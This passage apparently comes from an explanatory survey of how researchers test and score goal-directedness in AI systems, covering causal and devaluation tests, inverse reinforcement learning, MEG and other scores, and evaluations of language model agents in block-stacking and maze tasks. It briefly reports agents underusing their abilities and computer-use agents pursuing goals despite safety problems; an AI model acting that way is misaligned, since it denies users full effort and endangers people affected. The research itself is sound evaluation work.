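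Two further steps identify the mouse's goal. The experimenter first makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position, as in the last row, and then changes the ice again. If the mouse no longer responds to the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. The experimenter then restores the link between position and cheese, but places the mouse on a random side whatever it chooses. If the mouse no longer responds to where the cheese is, it had been responding because its choice made a difference. Kenton and colleagues' procedure then labels D a decision and U the objective it serves.

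The second step excludes variables that only react. The smell of cheese in the middle square also changes when the cheese moves, but it would still change even if it had no effect on anything.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the right graph under strong assumptions, such as that the agent always chooses the best available policy and breaks ties in a fixed way. A real mouse may fail to respond because it is slow or confused. Randomness is less of a problem, because the procedure compares decision rules rather than single choices. A mouse that goes right 80% of the time before the cheese moves and 20% afterwards has clearly adapted.

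The mouse must also be able to find out about the change. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, illustrate this with the example of Mr Jones, who waters his lawn to keep it green. If he knows that someone has replaced the grass with a type that needs less water, he can change how often he waters. If something affects the grass only after he has chosen his policy, he can't adapt, so we can't learn anything about his goals from his behaviour.

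The causal test and the devaluation test can give different results for a model-free learner. In the causal test, Kenton and colleagues let the mouse learn over many trials and measure its policy once learning has settled. A model-free mouse would pass because it would eventually discover that the cheese had moved. It would fail the devaluation test, which measures its first choice after the change. Reporting both results is better than picking one, and MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly and effectively a system adapts.

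### A procedure for the refund agent

A tester can apply both ideas to the refund agent by changing what a refund achieves. Suppose that the shop's rules allow two ways to pay the €40, a card refund and a bank transfer, and that the agent normally chooses the card. (All details and figures here are illustrative.) The procedure has five steps:

1. Write down the goal under test, which is that each customer ends up with exactly what the shop owes her.
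2. Write a notice that changes the value of the outcome. The customer's bank has already returned the €40, so any further payment would pay her twice.
3. Write a second notice that breaks the link. Because of a fault, a card refund marks the order as refunded but sends no money, while bank transfers still work.
4. Write control notices of similar length and tone about things that do not affect this case, such as a returned payment for a different order or a fault in gift cards.
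5. Run each version 100 times with a cleared memory and a new seed, and stop each run at the first payment, refusal or transfer to a human employee.

The notices describe consequences without recommending an action. If the second notice ended with "so use bank transfers", the tester would be measuring whether the agent follows an instruction. The test stops at the first decision because an error message after a failed payment could teach the agent what to do next. Withholding food from the rats serves the same purpose. Looking up the order doesn't count as a decision, because every version needs to do it.

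Four versions of the agent might produce these results:

| What drives the agent | Card refunds: no notice | Control notices | Already repaid | Card fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving customers what the shop owes | 95 | 93 | 6 | 9 |
| A fixed response to eligible orders | 95 | 94 | 93 | 94 |
| Caution after any warning | 95 | 21 | 18 | 20 |
| Closing cases quickly | 95 | 94 | 92 | 93 |

The first version refunds in 93 runs with a control notice and in 6 when the bank has already repaid the customer, a drop of 87 percentage points with a margin of error of about 7. The cautious version's refunds drop from 95 to 18, but any alarming notice has nearly the same effect. Without the controls, this drop would look like sensitivity to the outcome.

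The fixed response and the case-closing goal produce almost identical results, because neither notice changes how fast a case closes. So if behaviour does not change, the tester may have changed a consequence that is irrelevant to the agent's goal. To separate the two, the tester could write a notice saying that card refunds now wait a day for approval, while transfers close the case at once. The version with the case-closing goal should switch to transfers, while the version with a fixed response should keep using the card.

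### What can mislead the tester

The agent may misread the notice or fail to connect it with the case. In de Wit and colleagues' coin experiment, 6 of the 43 human participants also appeared not to have fully understood the instructions. To check the agent's understanding, the tester can ask it, after it has decided, where the money from a card refund would go. Asking earlier would draw its attention to the fault and could change the decision. If the agent answers wrongly, the run is weak evidence about its goal. The tester should also look for conflicting instructions. If the shop's rules required refunds to the original card, an agent that kept using the card might understand the fault but consider itself bound by the rule.

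An agent can also understand the change but lack the skill to act on it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that consistent failure may reflect limited capability rather than missing goals, so it tests capability before goal-directedness in a grid world. The tester could first ask the refund agent directly to make a bank transfer. If it often enters the account number in the wrong field, its preference for card refunds may reflect that difficulty rather than habit.

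Imitation creates the opposite risk, that an agent passes the test without pursuing the goal. The text that language models learn from must contain many stories in which staff stop using a broken payment system. A model could continue such a story without representing the effect of its own payment. Miehling and colleagues describe a language model's knowledge of outcomes as correlations between prompts and responses. They rate autonomous cars higher on this measure because a car models how steering and braking change its position.

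To make imitation a less plausible explanation, the tester can use arrangements unlikely to appear in any text. For example, they could name the two payment tools Alder and Birch and decide at random, before each run, which pays the customer and which charges her. An agent that merely repeats familiar phrases about refunds would choose the right tool about half the time. An agent that picks the paying tool in 95 of 100 runs is using the stated consequences. It may well have learned to do so from human writing, but its choices still depend on what its payments achieve.

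## Scoring goal-directedness from recorded behaviour

To test the refund agent with notices about failed payments, an evaluator has to control what the agent reads. An auditor who arrives later may have only a log of requests, order records and decisions. Several researchers have proposed scores for how strongly a system's behaviour suggests that it pursues a goal. The obstacle for all of these scores is that every behaviour fits some goal, as Abel and colleagues illustrated with a broken thermostat.

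### Every behaviour fits some goal

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to infer which rewards a system is pursuing from its behaviour. A reward of zero for every action fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal. The survey *Inverse Optimization* (2021) lists this as a common weakness of such methods, and according to *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), no single experiment can rule out a constant reward.

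A constant goal is useless as an explanation. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) points out that attributing one to a system leads to no false predictions only because it leads to no real predictions.

Excluding constant rewards does not solve the problem, because many other reward functions share the same optimal policy. Take any reward R for moving from state s to state s′ by action a, and any function Φ that assigns a number to each state. The reward

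R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

has the same optimal policy as R, where γ is the weight of the next step's reward relative to this one's. Suppose that R gives the refund agent one point for each correctly settled case, that γ is 1, and that Φ is 5 for the state "order found" and zero for all others. Under R′ the agent gains five points when it finds an order and loses five when it moves on. These cancel in every completed case, so the best policy is unchanged. Yet R′ makes it look as if the agent values finding orders for its own sake.

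More data of the same sort does not help identify the true reward function. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) tested a method in a simulation with 10 states and 5 actions, giving it complete knowledge of the optimal policy and of how the environment worked. The method found a reward function that closely reproduced the policy but differed from the true one.

A useful score therefore needs a stricter test than whether some goal fits the behaviour, such as whether a goal predicts the behaviour better than some alternative does. The three scores that follow differ mainly in the alternative they use.

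### Agents against devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of predicting a system's behaviour. A "device" description states directly what the system does in each situation. An "agent" description states what the system is trying to achieve and derives its actions from that. Every system can be described both ways, so the two descriptions are compared by how well they predict its behaviour. The agent description can predict better even when the system only reacts. For example, part of the Go program AlphaGo simply maps board positions to moves, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description of it than a list of its weights.

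The calculation has three steps:

1. List the possible device rules and the possible goals, and give each a prior weight.
2. Work out the probability that each one gives to the recorded actions. The weighted average over the devices is M_d, and the average over the goals is M_g.
3. Apply Bayes' rule. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the system is an agent is M_g / (M_g + M_d).

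Both descriptions allow for mistakes. The agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action otherwise, and the calculation averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1. If there are two possible actions and one of them is best each time, a goal that explains k of T decisions gives the record a probability of

k! (T − k)! / (T + 1)!

A device learns each situation separately, so the same formula applies to each situation and the results are multiplied together.

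Suppose the log contains five refunds for orders that qualify and five refusals for orders that do not. The goal of applying the shop's rules explains all ten decisions, which gives 1/11. A device that distinguishes only qualifying from non-qualifying orders takes the same action five times in each of two situations, which gives 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36. The probability of an agent is then 36/47, or about 0.77.

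Now suppose that all ten customers phrased their requests differently and the device description treats each phrasing as a new situation. That description gives each decision a probability of 1/2 and the whole record a probability of 1/1,024, so the probability that the system is an agent rises to 0.99. Correct decisions in varied circumstances are better evidence of a goal than the same number in repeated circumstances, because one goal covers all the circumstances, while a device description needs a separate entry for each.

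The result also depends on which goals the evaluator lists. If the system pays all ten customers, the goal of applying the rules explains only half of its decisions, and the probability that the system is an agent rather than the device with two situations is about 0.01. If the evaluator adds "pay everyone" as a second, equally likely goal, the probability rises to 0.62, although the log is the same.

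Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons, which were the goals. The devices reacted to the square ahead and the last move. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability under each description, so a lower number means a better prediction.

| Behaviour | As a device | As an agent | Better description |
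|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Changes balloons on the way | 64.5 | 30.3 if goals can change, 92.1 if not | Agent, if goals can change |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

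The triangle that took nearly twice as long as necessary still counts as an agent, with odds of about 100,000 to 1, because it reached a hard-to-reach balloon. The triangle that changed balloons counts as an agent only if the agent description allows the goal to change. An auditor who assumes one fixed goal could therefore mistake a system whose goal has drifted for one that has no goal.

The last row shows a weakness of comparing only two descriptions. Guessing uniformly among four moves would score 138.6 over 100 steps, which is better than either description, so the 0.92 means only that the device description fit the behaviour slightly less badly than the other one.

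The choice of devices matters as much as the choice of goals. If the devices include every possible computer program, some of them contain a planner and can imitate any agent with a fixed amount of extra code, which limits how strong the evidence for an agent can become. Orseau and colleagues consider penalising programs that take long to run, but then everything may look like an agent, because the agent description isn't penalised for the time its planning takes. They suggest lowering the weights of the goals to compensate. They accept that the final probability is subjective and depends on the observer's assumptions.

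### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott and colleagues turn the intentional stance into a number, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). The evaluator starts with a utility function U, which says how good each outcome would be. For every average utility that some policy could achieve, the evaluator finds the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. These policies serve as models of systems that pursue U with different degrees of competence. The score is the amount by which the best of these models predicts the actual policy π better than a uniform guess does:

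MEG_U(π) = max over models m of E_π[ Σ ( log m(a | x) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here a is the action taken, x is what the system observed, n is the number of available actions, and the sum runs over the decisions. For each decision, each model uses the same softmax form that language models use to choose tokens, with expected utilities in place of token scores. The parameter β measures competence and corresponds to 1/T, the inverse of the sampling temperature. At β = 0 the model chooses at random, and as β grows it becomes more likely to choose the best action.

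The simplest case has two actions, one with utility 1 and the other with utility 0. A model that achieves an average utility of q must choose the good action with probability q. If the system chooses it with probability p, the average log probability is

p log₂ q + (1 − p) log₂(1 − q)

This is highest when q = p. For p = 0.9, the maximum is 0.9 × (−0.152) + 0.1 × (−3.322) = −0.469. A uniform guess gives log₂(1/2) = −1, so the score is −0.469 − (−1) = 0.53 bits.

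| Probability of the good action | Log probability under the best model | Log probability under a uniform guess | MEG in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | −0.47 | −1 | 0.53 |
| 0.75 | −0.81 | −1 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms. The mouse in their example, which moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8, scores 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits.

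In this case, the score is the number of bits per decision that an observer saves by stating the goal and listing the exceptions, as in Dennett's account of noisy patterns. Unlike that account, MEG does not subtract the bits needed to state the goal, so it penalizes a convoluted utility function no more than a simple one.

### Variation that costs nothing

Suppose the refund agent can refund the card, send a bank transfer or refuse. Both payments serve the goal equally well, so each has utility 1, and a refusal has utility 0. The most random model with average utility q gives each payment probability q/2 and refusal probability 1 − q. At q = 1, each payment has probability 1/2 and refusal has probability 0.

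An agent that always pays by card fits this last model best. Each of its actions has probability 1/2 under the model and 1/3 under a uniform guess, so it scores log₂(1/2) − log₂(1/3) = 0.58 bits. An agent that picks a payment method at random gets the same score, because each of its actions also has probability 1/2 under the model. Although two runs of the first agent always agree and two runs of the second agree only half the time, this difference does not change the MEG score because it does not affect the goal.

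If either agent starts refusing 10% of the time, its score falls to 0.22 bits. Random variation lowers the score when it makes the agent worse at achieving the goal, but not when the agent is choosing among equally good actions.

This holds only while the evaluator keeps the goal fixed. When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score over a whole class of utility functions. If that class includes "pay by card", the first agent's score rises to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, while the second agent's stays at 0.58. If the class includes every preference among the actions, the score of a single decision like this one measures only how predictable the action is. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic policy then gets the maximum score, and that scoring a language model against the text it produces would reveal little. They avoid the problem by defining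 goals over outcomes rather than actions.

### Systems that do the opposite

A system that always chooses the bad one of two actions scores 1 bit, the same as a system that always chooses the good one. The model that fits it best has a β of minus infinity. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that the score measures how unlikely the system's performance is to be an accident, and that reliable failure is as unlikely to happen by accident as reliable success. They also offer a version that gives a negative score to any policy that does worse than random choice.

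With three options, the unsigned score can mislead badly. An agent that always refuses scores 1.58 bits towards the goal of paying customers, while one that always pays scores 0.58. This is because only one action is the worst, so always choosing it is less likely to happen by chance than always choosing one of the two best. An auditor should use the signed score, which is −1.58 for the agent that refuses.

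The next table adds MEG scores to the earlier comparison of noisy and consistent agents, which used four invented versions of the refund agent. It also includes a fifth version that always does the opposite of what the shop's rules require. Each version can only pay or refuse, and half of the orders qualify for a refund. The goal being tested is to follow the shop's rules.

| Version | Decisions that follow the rules | Identical pairs that agree | Signed MEG in bits |
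|---|---|---|---|
| Always pays | 50% | 100% | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Follows the rules, with much noise | 80% | 68% | 0.28 |
| Follows the rules, with little noise | 98% | 96% | 0.86 |
| Reverses the rules | 0% | 100% | −1 |

The score of zero for the version that always pays depends on the mix of orders. If 90% of orders qualified, that version would follow the rules 90% of the time and score 0.53 bits, even though it would still ignore the delivery date. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the score applies only to the situations in which the evaluator measured it.

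### MEG in a larger environment

MacDermott and colleagues computed MEG in a grid of 4 by 10 squares where the system walks from one top corner to the other, avoiding a cliff between them while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. When they replaced more of a good policy's moves with random ones, the score for the true reward fell from 2.4 at 10% to 0.2 at 50% and almost to zero at 70%. (These scores use natural logarithms and add up over many decisions.)

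A second experiment made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four. The score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 21.4 and then 16.8, before rising slightly to 18.9. A larger goal lets more policies succeed, so success is weaker evidence of a purpose. The score for an unknown goal stayed between 32 and 36 because the system always headed for the nearest goal squares, and the method identified only those squares, rather than all of them, as its goal.

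MEG also can't distinguish an agent's means from its ends. Suppose the refund agent can affect a customer's satisfaction only through the money she receives. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in this case the agent's score for influencing the money, taken over all utility functions, is at least as high as its score for influencing her satisfaction. A high score for the money therefore doesn't show that money is the agent's ultimate goal.

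Recorded trajectories are enough to estimate what the system does, but MEG also requires the evaluator to be able to run other policies in the same environment to find out what they would achieve. Computing MEG may be intractable in large environments.

### How many goals a policy would serve

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, do not ask the evaluator to name a goal. They ask whether a policy is more typical of policies built for some reward than of policies picked at random. They use three ways of drawing a policy:

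- **Uniform policy sampling:** draw from all policies with equal probability.
- **Uniform reward sampling:** draw a random reward function, then take a policy that is optimal or nearly optimal for it.
- **Uniform sparsity sampling:** do the same, but with rewards at only some states or transitions, which favours policies that look far ahead.

The score G is a ratio of likelihoods, for example

G(π) = P(π | uniform reward sampling) / P(π | uniform policy sampling)

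For example, suppose a robot moves between a kitchen and a hall. In each room it can stay or switch, so it has four deterministic policies, each with probability 1/4 under uniform policy sampling. Each room has a random reward that the robot collects whenever it ends a step there, so the optimal policy is to go to the room with the higher reward and stay. Either room is equally likely to have the higher reward, so "go to the kitchen and stay" and "go to the hall and stay" each have probability 1/2 under uniform reward sampling and score G = (1/2)/(1/4) = 2. The other two policies, "always stay" and "always switch", score zero because they are optimal only if the two rewards are exactly equal, which has probability zero.

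Each of the four policies always gives the same action for the same input, so repeatability doesn't explain why their scores differ. The zero reward would make all four optimal, but this method has no chance of drawing it.

Larger problems have too many reward functions to list, so Xu and Rivera generate equal numbers of policies by two of the methods and train a classifier to predict which method produced each one. If c is the classifier's probability that a policy came from the more goal-directed method, then G = c / (1 − c). For the robot that goes to the kitchen, c is 2/3 and G is again 2.

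The classifiers were trained on 10,000 random environments, each with 10 states and 4 actions. The most useful clue was whether the policy chose to stay where it was. Policies the classifiers rated as more goal-directed stayed put less often and moved to states with more onward options.

To extend the idea to language models, the researchers fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems. Some versions learned from one randomly chosen token in each text, some from ten and some from all of them. A classifier applied to the models' internal activity ranked these versions in the right order, even on a second set of problems. This is weak evidence about goals, because a model that learned from one token in each text had sparse feedback but need not have learned to pursue a distant outcome. The classifier may have detected only how much feedback each model received.

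### Ability, purpose and the choice of goal

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no such score measures an objective property. Some of their examples concern systems that cannot affect the supposed goal. If a maze contains no cheese, a mouse that searches for cheese gets no more of it than one that wanders. They accept that MEG gives both mice a score of zero, but object that all behaviours are then equally goal-directed towards the cheese. This objection is weak if the score measures evidence of goal-directedness, as MacDermott and colleagues intend, because behaviour in a maze without cheese provides no such evidence.

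A more serious problem is that MEG does not separate ability from purpose. A refund agent that tries to apply the rules but counts days so badly that it gets only 60% of cases right scores 0.03 bits, the same as an agent that barely tries. A score that accounted for what a system can do could distinguish the two agents. Conversely, a lookup table that the shop's staff had filled in correctly would score a full bit for following the rules, so MEG cannot show whether a machine like Block's has goals of its own.

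Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. Likewise, "follow the shop's rules" and "refund anything delivered in the last 30 days" receive the same score if the log contains no case where they differ. The evaluator can tell them apart by adding a case, such as a damaged kettle that the rules cover after day 30, but must first think of both descriptions.

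Their objection about groups is to the causal models behind MEG, which treat one system as the agent and everything else as its environment. If two mice choose at the same moment and each one's best move depends on the other's, the dependencies form a loop that these models cannot represent. Game-theoretic methods exist for such cases, but the computation they need grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A version of this problem arises for the refund agent when customers learn which claims it checks and adjust their requests.

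Looking inside the system may not reveal its goal either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and trained probes to identify a network's task from its weights. The probes did no better than chance. They conclude that networks can implement the same goal in too many ways for a probe to recognise it. This does not refute Xu and Rivera, who used a classifier on the networks' activity to detect sparse training, not a particular task. Sorting points into two groups is also a doubtful example of having a goal.

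Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes the fit between a system and the model an evaluator chose for it. They want evaluators to state their assumptions and observe systems in realistic simulations with other agents, but they do not reject the scores. Stating assumptions matches the advice to write down a reference frame, which for MEG would include the utility function, the variables and the mix of cases.

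### What a complete record leaves open

Even an auditor who knows a system's goal may be unable to predict what it will do in new circumstances. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) makes three assumptions that favour the observer: the system knows the true effects of its decisions in the familiar environment, it always chooses what it believes is best, and the observer can see the results of every decision.

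In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments whose effects depend on the patient's blood pressure. The observer knows how often patients do well under each treatment. Doctors then give all the patients another drug that holds their blood pressure at one level. Two beliefs about how the treatments work fit the existing record perfectly but now lead to opposite treatment choices.

| Situation | Patients who do well with treatment 0 | Patients who do well with treatment 1 |
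|---|---|---|
| Familiar environment, on either belief | 40% | 60% |
| After the second drug, on the first belief | 20% | 80% |
| After the second drug, on the second belief | 80% | 40% |

The record still narrows the range of the AI's possible expected advantage for treatment 1 after the second drug, from between −1 and +1 without a record to between −0.4 and +0.8. Since this range includes both positive and negative values, the observer can't rule out either treatment. In other cases the range excludes zero, and the observer can be certain that the AI will avoid a particular decision. Observing the AI in several environments narrows the range. If the observer knows that something about the environment will change but not how, no record can rule out any decision.

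Uncertainty about the goal widens the range further. Suppose the AI pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with the doctors' measure in at least 90% of the cases where that measure shows a good result. The lower limit on the advantage of treatment 1 then falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If the relationship between the two ideas of health is unknown, the limit is −1, and the record provides no information about the AI's next choice.

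For the refund agent, these results favour experiments, such as the notice about the card fault, over longer logs of ordinary refunds.

Bellot and colleagues also assume that the system has taken every available decision at least occasionally in each situation, which rules out fully deterministic policies. If the refund agent never pays on day 45, an observer cannot learn from its log what such a payment would lead to. A perfectly repeatable system is therefore easier to predict in familiar cases, but its record gives the observer less information about unfamiliar ones. A shop could fill the gap by having the agent make some choices at random in a simulated store, where a wrong refund costs nothing.

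## Testing a language model agent for goals

If two refund agents both decide 60% of cases correctly, MEG cannot distinguish one that is bad at counting days from one that can count them but usually doesn't. To tell them apart, a tester has to find out whether each agent can count days.

### Measuring ability separately

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They score it as

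GD = (E[R] − E[R₀]) / (E[R_c] − E[R₀])

Here E[R] is the model's average reward on the task, E[R₀] is the average for random actions, and E[R_c] is the average the model would earn if it made full use of its abilities. A model that uses its abilities fully scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. A score above 1 means the tester has underestimated the model's abilities.

In the refund example, a coin toss would decide 50% of cases correctly. All figures for the refund agents are illustrative. When the tester checks each part of the job separately, the first agent always finds the right order but decides correctly only 60% of the time, even when given the delivery date. Its expected performance is therefore 60%, and its score is 0.10/0.10 = 1. The second agent finds the right order 96% of the time and decides correctly from a given date 97% of the time. If it decides correctly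 half the time after finding the wrong order, it should get 0.96 × 0.97 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 95% of cases right. It gets 60%, so its score is 0.10/0.45 = 0.22.

Everitt and colleagues' tasks take place on a simulated table with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. A model can measure a block any number of times, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. In the Information Gathering task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. If two blocks are 9.0 and 8.5 cm high, one reading of each identifies the taller block about 66% of the time, while averaging nine readings of each does so about 89% of the time.

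To calculate the expected performance, the researchers first ask the model only to estimate the height of one block, and record its errors. A simulation then draws errors from this record, adds them to the true heights of all the blocks, and stacks the two that now seem tallest. The average over 10,000 repetitions is the performance expected if the model measures as carefully as it did when measuring was its only task.

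In the Cognitive Effort task, the model receives the heights and must design two towers of nearly equal height. The relevant abilities are thinking of possible arrangements, working out their heights and selecting the best one. In the Plan and Execute task, the model must also build the towers, while a fifth of its actions go wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia text sometimes interrupts it. A fourth task combines all of this with unknown heights.

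### Abilities that models leave unused

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most models did not use their abilities fully, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so. They seemed to fall slightly short on the Information Gathering and combined tasks, but the margins of error were too wide to be sure.

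Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, then built a poor tower without doing so.

The score differs from task success. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building specified towers, but they did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers, so they scored lower. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made mistakes on the same task but scored highly because they did about as well as their separate abilities predicted.

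The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. This suggests that the score measures a lasting property of a model, though every task involved blocks.

Models often do worse as a conversation grows longer, which could also explain the results. The researchers therefore led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time within a single conversation. They generally did better this way than on the whole task, so length does not fully explain their low scores. The researchers did not run this check on the OpenAI or Anthropic models.

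Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance only a little, leaving it well below what the model's abilities predicted, and a discouraging prompt made performance worse. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, found a similar asymmetry in five older models. Discouraging prompts reliably reduced effort and performance, while encouraging ones had mixed effects. But a model told there is "no point in trying hard" may treat this as an instruction to write less.

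The score depends on the assumption that models do their best on the subtasks. If a refund agent neglected every job equally, its expected performance would also be low, and it could still score 1. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep answers short and finish quickly, which conflicts with measuring a block twenty times, so a low score may reflect a competing goal rather than a lack of goals.

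### Newer models and other explanations

Later studies found related effects but used different tasks and scores, so they do not directly replicate these results. The closest is *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026), which tested open-weight models and Claude Opus 5, a much newer model than Everitt and colleagues' eight. These models made substantially more errors when one prompt combined several tasks that they could reliably solve one at a time. They also used far fewer tokens on each task, even when they had plenty of room for more.

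A second goal can also make a model less likely to choose a step that it is able to choose. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, to study situations in which the agent was holding an object at its destination but had to clean, heat or cool it before putting it down. One model gave the necessary step a probability of 14.6% and the easier step, putting the object down, 63.8%. When the researchers removed the easier step from the goal, the probability of the necessary step rose to 77.6%. It rose in all six models.

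However, combining steps may be a separate ability from solving them. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) tested a small Llama 3 model on problems whose steps it could each solve separately. When it had to combine the steps, it failed 20% to 100% of the problems, depending on the task. The failure rate was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, which reasons at length before answering. A low GD score could therefore reflect poor planning rather than low effort. Everitt and colleagues checked the logs for this and found that models nearly always had the right approach, though on three of the tasks some needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

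An agent may also fail to react to something useful it has seen. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer et al., 2026) studied agents in environments that contained ready-made solutions. In over 90% of attempts on one benchmark, the agents saw documentation for a command that returns the complete solution, but they used the command in fewer than 7% of attempts. The researchers attribute this to a lack of curiosity, although an agent might also avoid such a command because it looks like cheating.

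A test that counts only completed actions can also miss a goal, because it mistakes an agent's inability for restraint. *Just Do It!?* (2025) scored computer-use agents separately on whether they set out to pursue a goal despite problems of safety or feasibility, and on whether they completed it. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, showed this intention in 84.4% of cases but completed the goal in only 21.1%.

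### An agent in a maze

A tester can calculate the best move from every square of a maze, so mistakes are easy to identify. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* uses mazes to test GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights. The model receives a text map of the whole maze and moves one square at a time towards a goal.

The mazes came in five sizes, from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and six wall densities, from an open floor to a maze without loops. The researchers generated ten mazes for each combination and ran the agent ten times in each, 3,000 runs in all. They set the temperature to 0.7 and stopped a run when it reached one and a half times the length of the shortest path. They used a search algorithm called A* to find the best moves.

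The agent became less accurate as the mazes grew harder. The share of its moves that were optimal fell from 97.3% in the smallest mazes to 78.7% in the largest, and from 100% on an open floor to 66.6% at the highest wall density. Its moves also varied more across runs, as measured by policy entropy, which the researchers estimated from how often the agent took each action. For example, a square where it always makes the same move contributes 0 bits, while a square where it goes right in nine runs and up in one contributes 0.47 bits.

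The high accuracy in easier mazes is evidence of goal-directedness, because no fixed response such as "go right" would work in so many layouts. Accuracy declined in harder mazes, as we would expect from an agent that seeks the goal but has limited ability. But the decline alone can't show whether the agent also made less effort.

The study also measures how far the agent's policy diverges from a reference policy that chooses with equal probability among the best moves. An agent can diverge from this reference without making mistakes. For example, if going right and going up are equally good, an agent that always goes right has a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.31 bits. Accuracy is therefore the better measure of whether the agent is serving its goal.

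### Equivalent mazes and useless keys

The researchers next changed the mazes without making them harder. They reflected the mazes, rotated them by 90 degrees, transposed them (so that rows became columns) or swapped the start and the goal. Across 300 pairs of mazes for each change, they found no significant difference in success or accuracy. The p-values ranged from 0.18 to 0.95, and the effects were small.

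These results do not prove that the agent is invariant. Suppose accuracy fell by an average of 1 percentage point after rotation, with a margin of error of 4 points. The difference would not be statistically significant, but the data would still be compatible with a 5-point fall. To support a claim of invariance, a tester should decide beforehand what difference is small enough to ignore, say 3 points in either direction, and check that the whole range covered by the margin of error lies within that limit.

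An average can also hide a bias. If the agent does better when the goal is on its right, reflecting a maze will help in some cases and hurt in others. With equal numbers of both, the average change will be zero. Comparing the agent's performance when the goal is on the right with its performance when the goal is on the left would reveal the bias.

Other mazes contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs, so it could handle a necessary intermediate step. When there was no door, it still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs but picked up the useless key in 17%. Three quarters of its suboptimal moves went towards the key.

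The researchers suggest that the model has learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. A simpler explanation is the prompt, which describes how keys work and stresses that the agent must pick up the key before it can open the door. A tester could distinguish between these explanations by replacing the key with an object that the prompt describes as useless.

In a further test, the key lay on one of two equally short paths, and the agent picked it up 67.3% of the time. An indifferent agent would take each path half the time, so this result suggests that the agent preferred either the key or that path regardless of the key. The researchers ran a matching maze without the key, but do not report how often the agent took the same path there. The success rate was 71.4% with the key and 75.5% without it, a gap that could easily arise by chance in about 100 pairs of runs.

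### What probes can decode

An agent that takes a wrong turn may have misread the map. To check for this, the researchers trained probes, which are small networks that predict facts from a model's internal activity. One probe predicted whether each square of the maze contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor.

This probe classified about 70% of squares correctly, and up to 75.7% in 11 × 11 mazes, where a simpler linear probe classified 39.1% correctly. It rarely missed the agent or the goal, but it often gave neighbouring squares the same labels. Its top predictions for their positions were off by less than two squares on average. Walls were harder to decode. After the model had reasoned about its next move, the probe's accuracy dropped from 75% to 60%.

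The researchers then compared the agent's moves with the best moves on the decoded map. On average, 82.5% of its moves were optimal on that map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 57.9% were right on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that many of the mistakes come from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. In an open area, two of the four possible moves often lead closer to a goal, so even a random wrong move would sometimes fit an inaccurate map. The agent's moves also matched the real maze slightly better overall than the decoded one, so the probe may miss information that the model uses.

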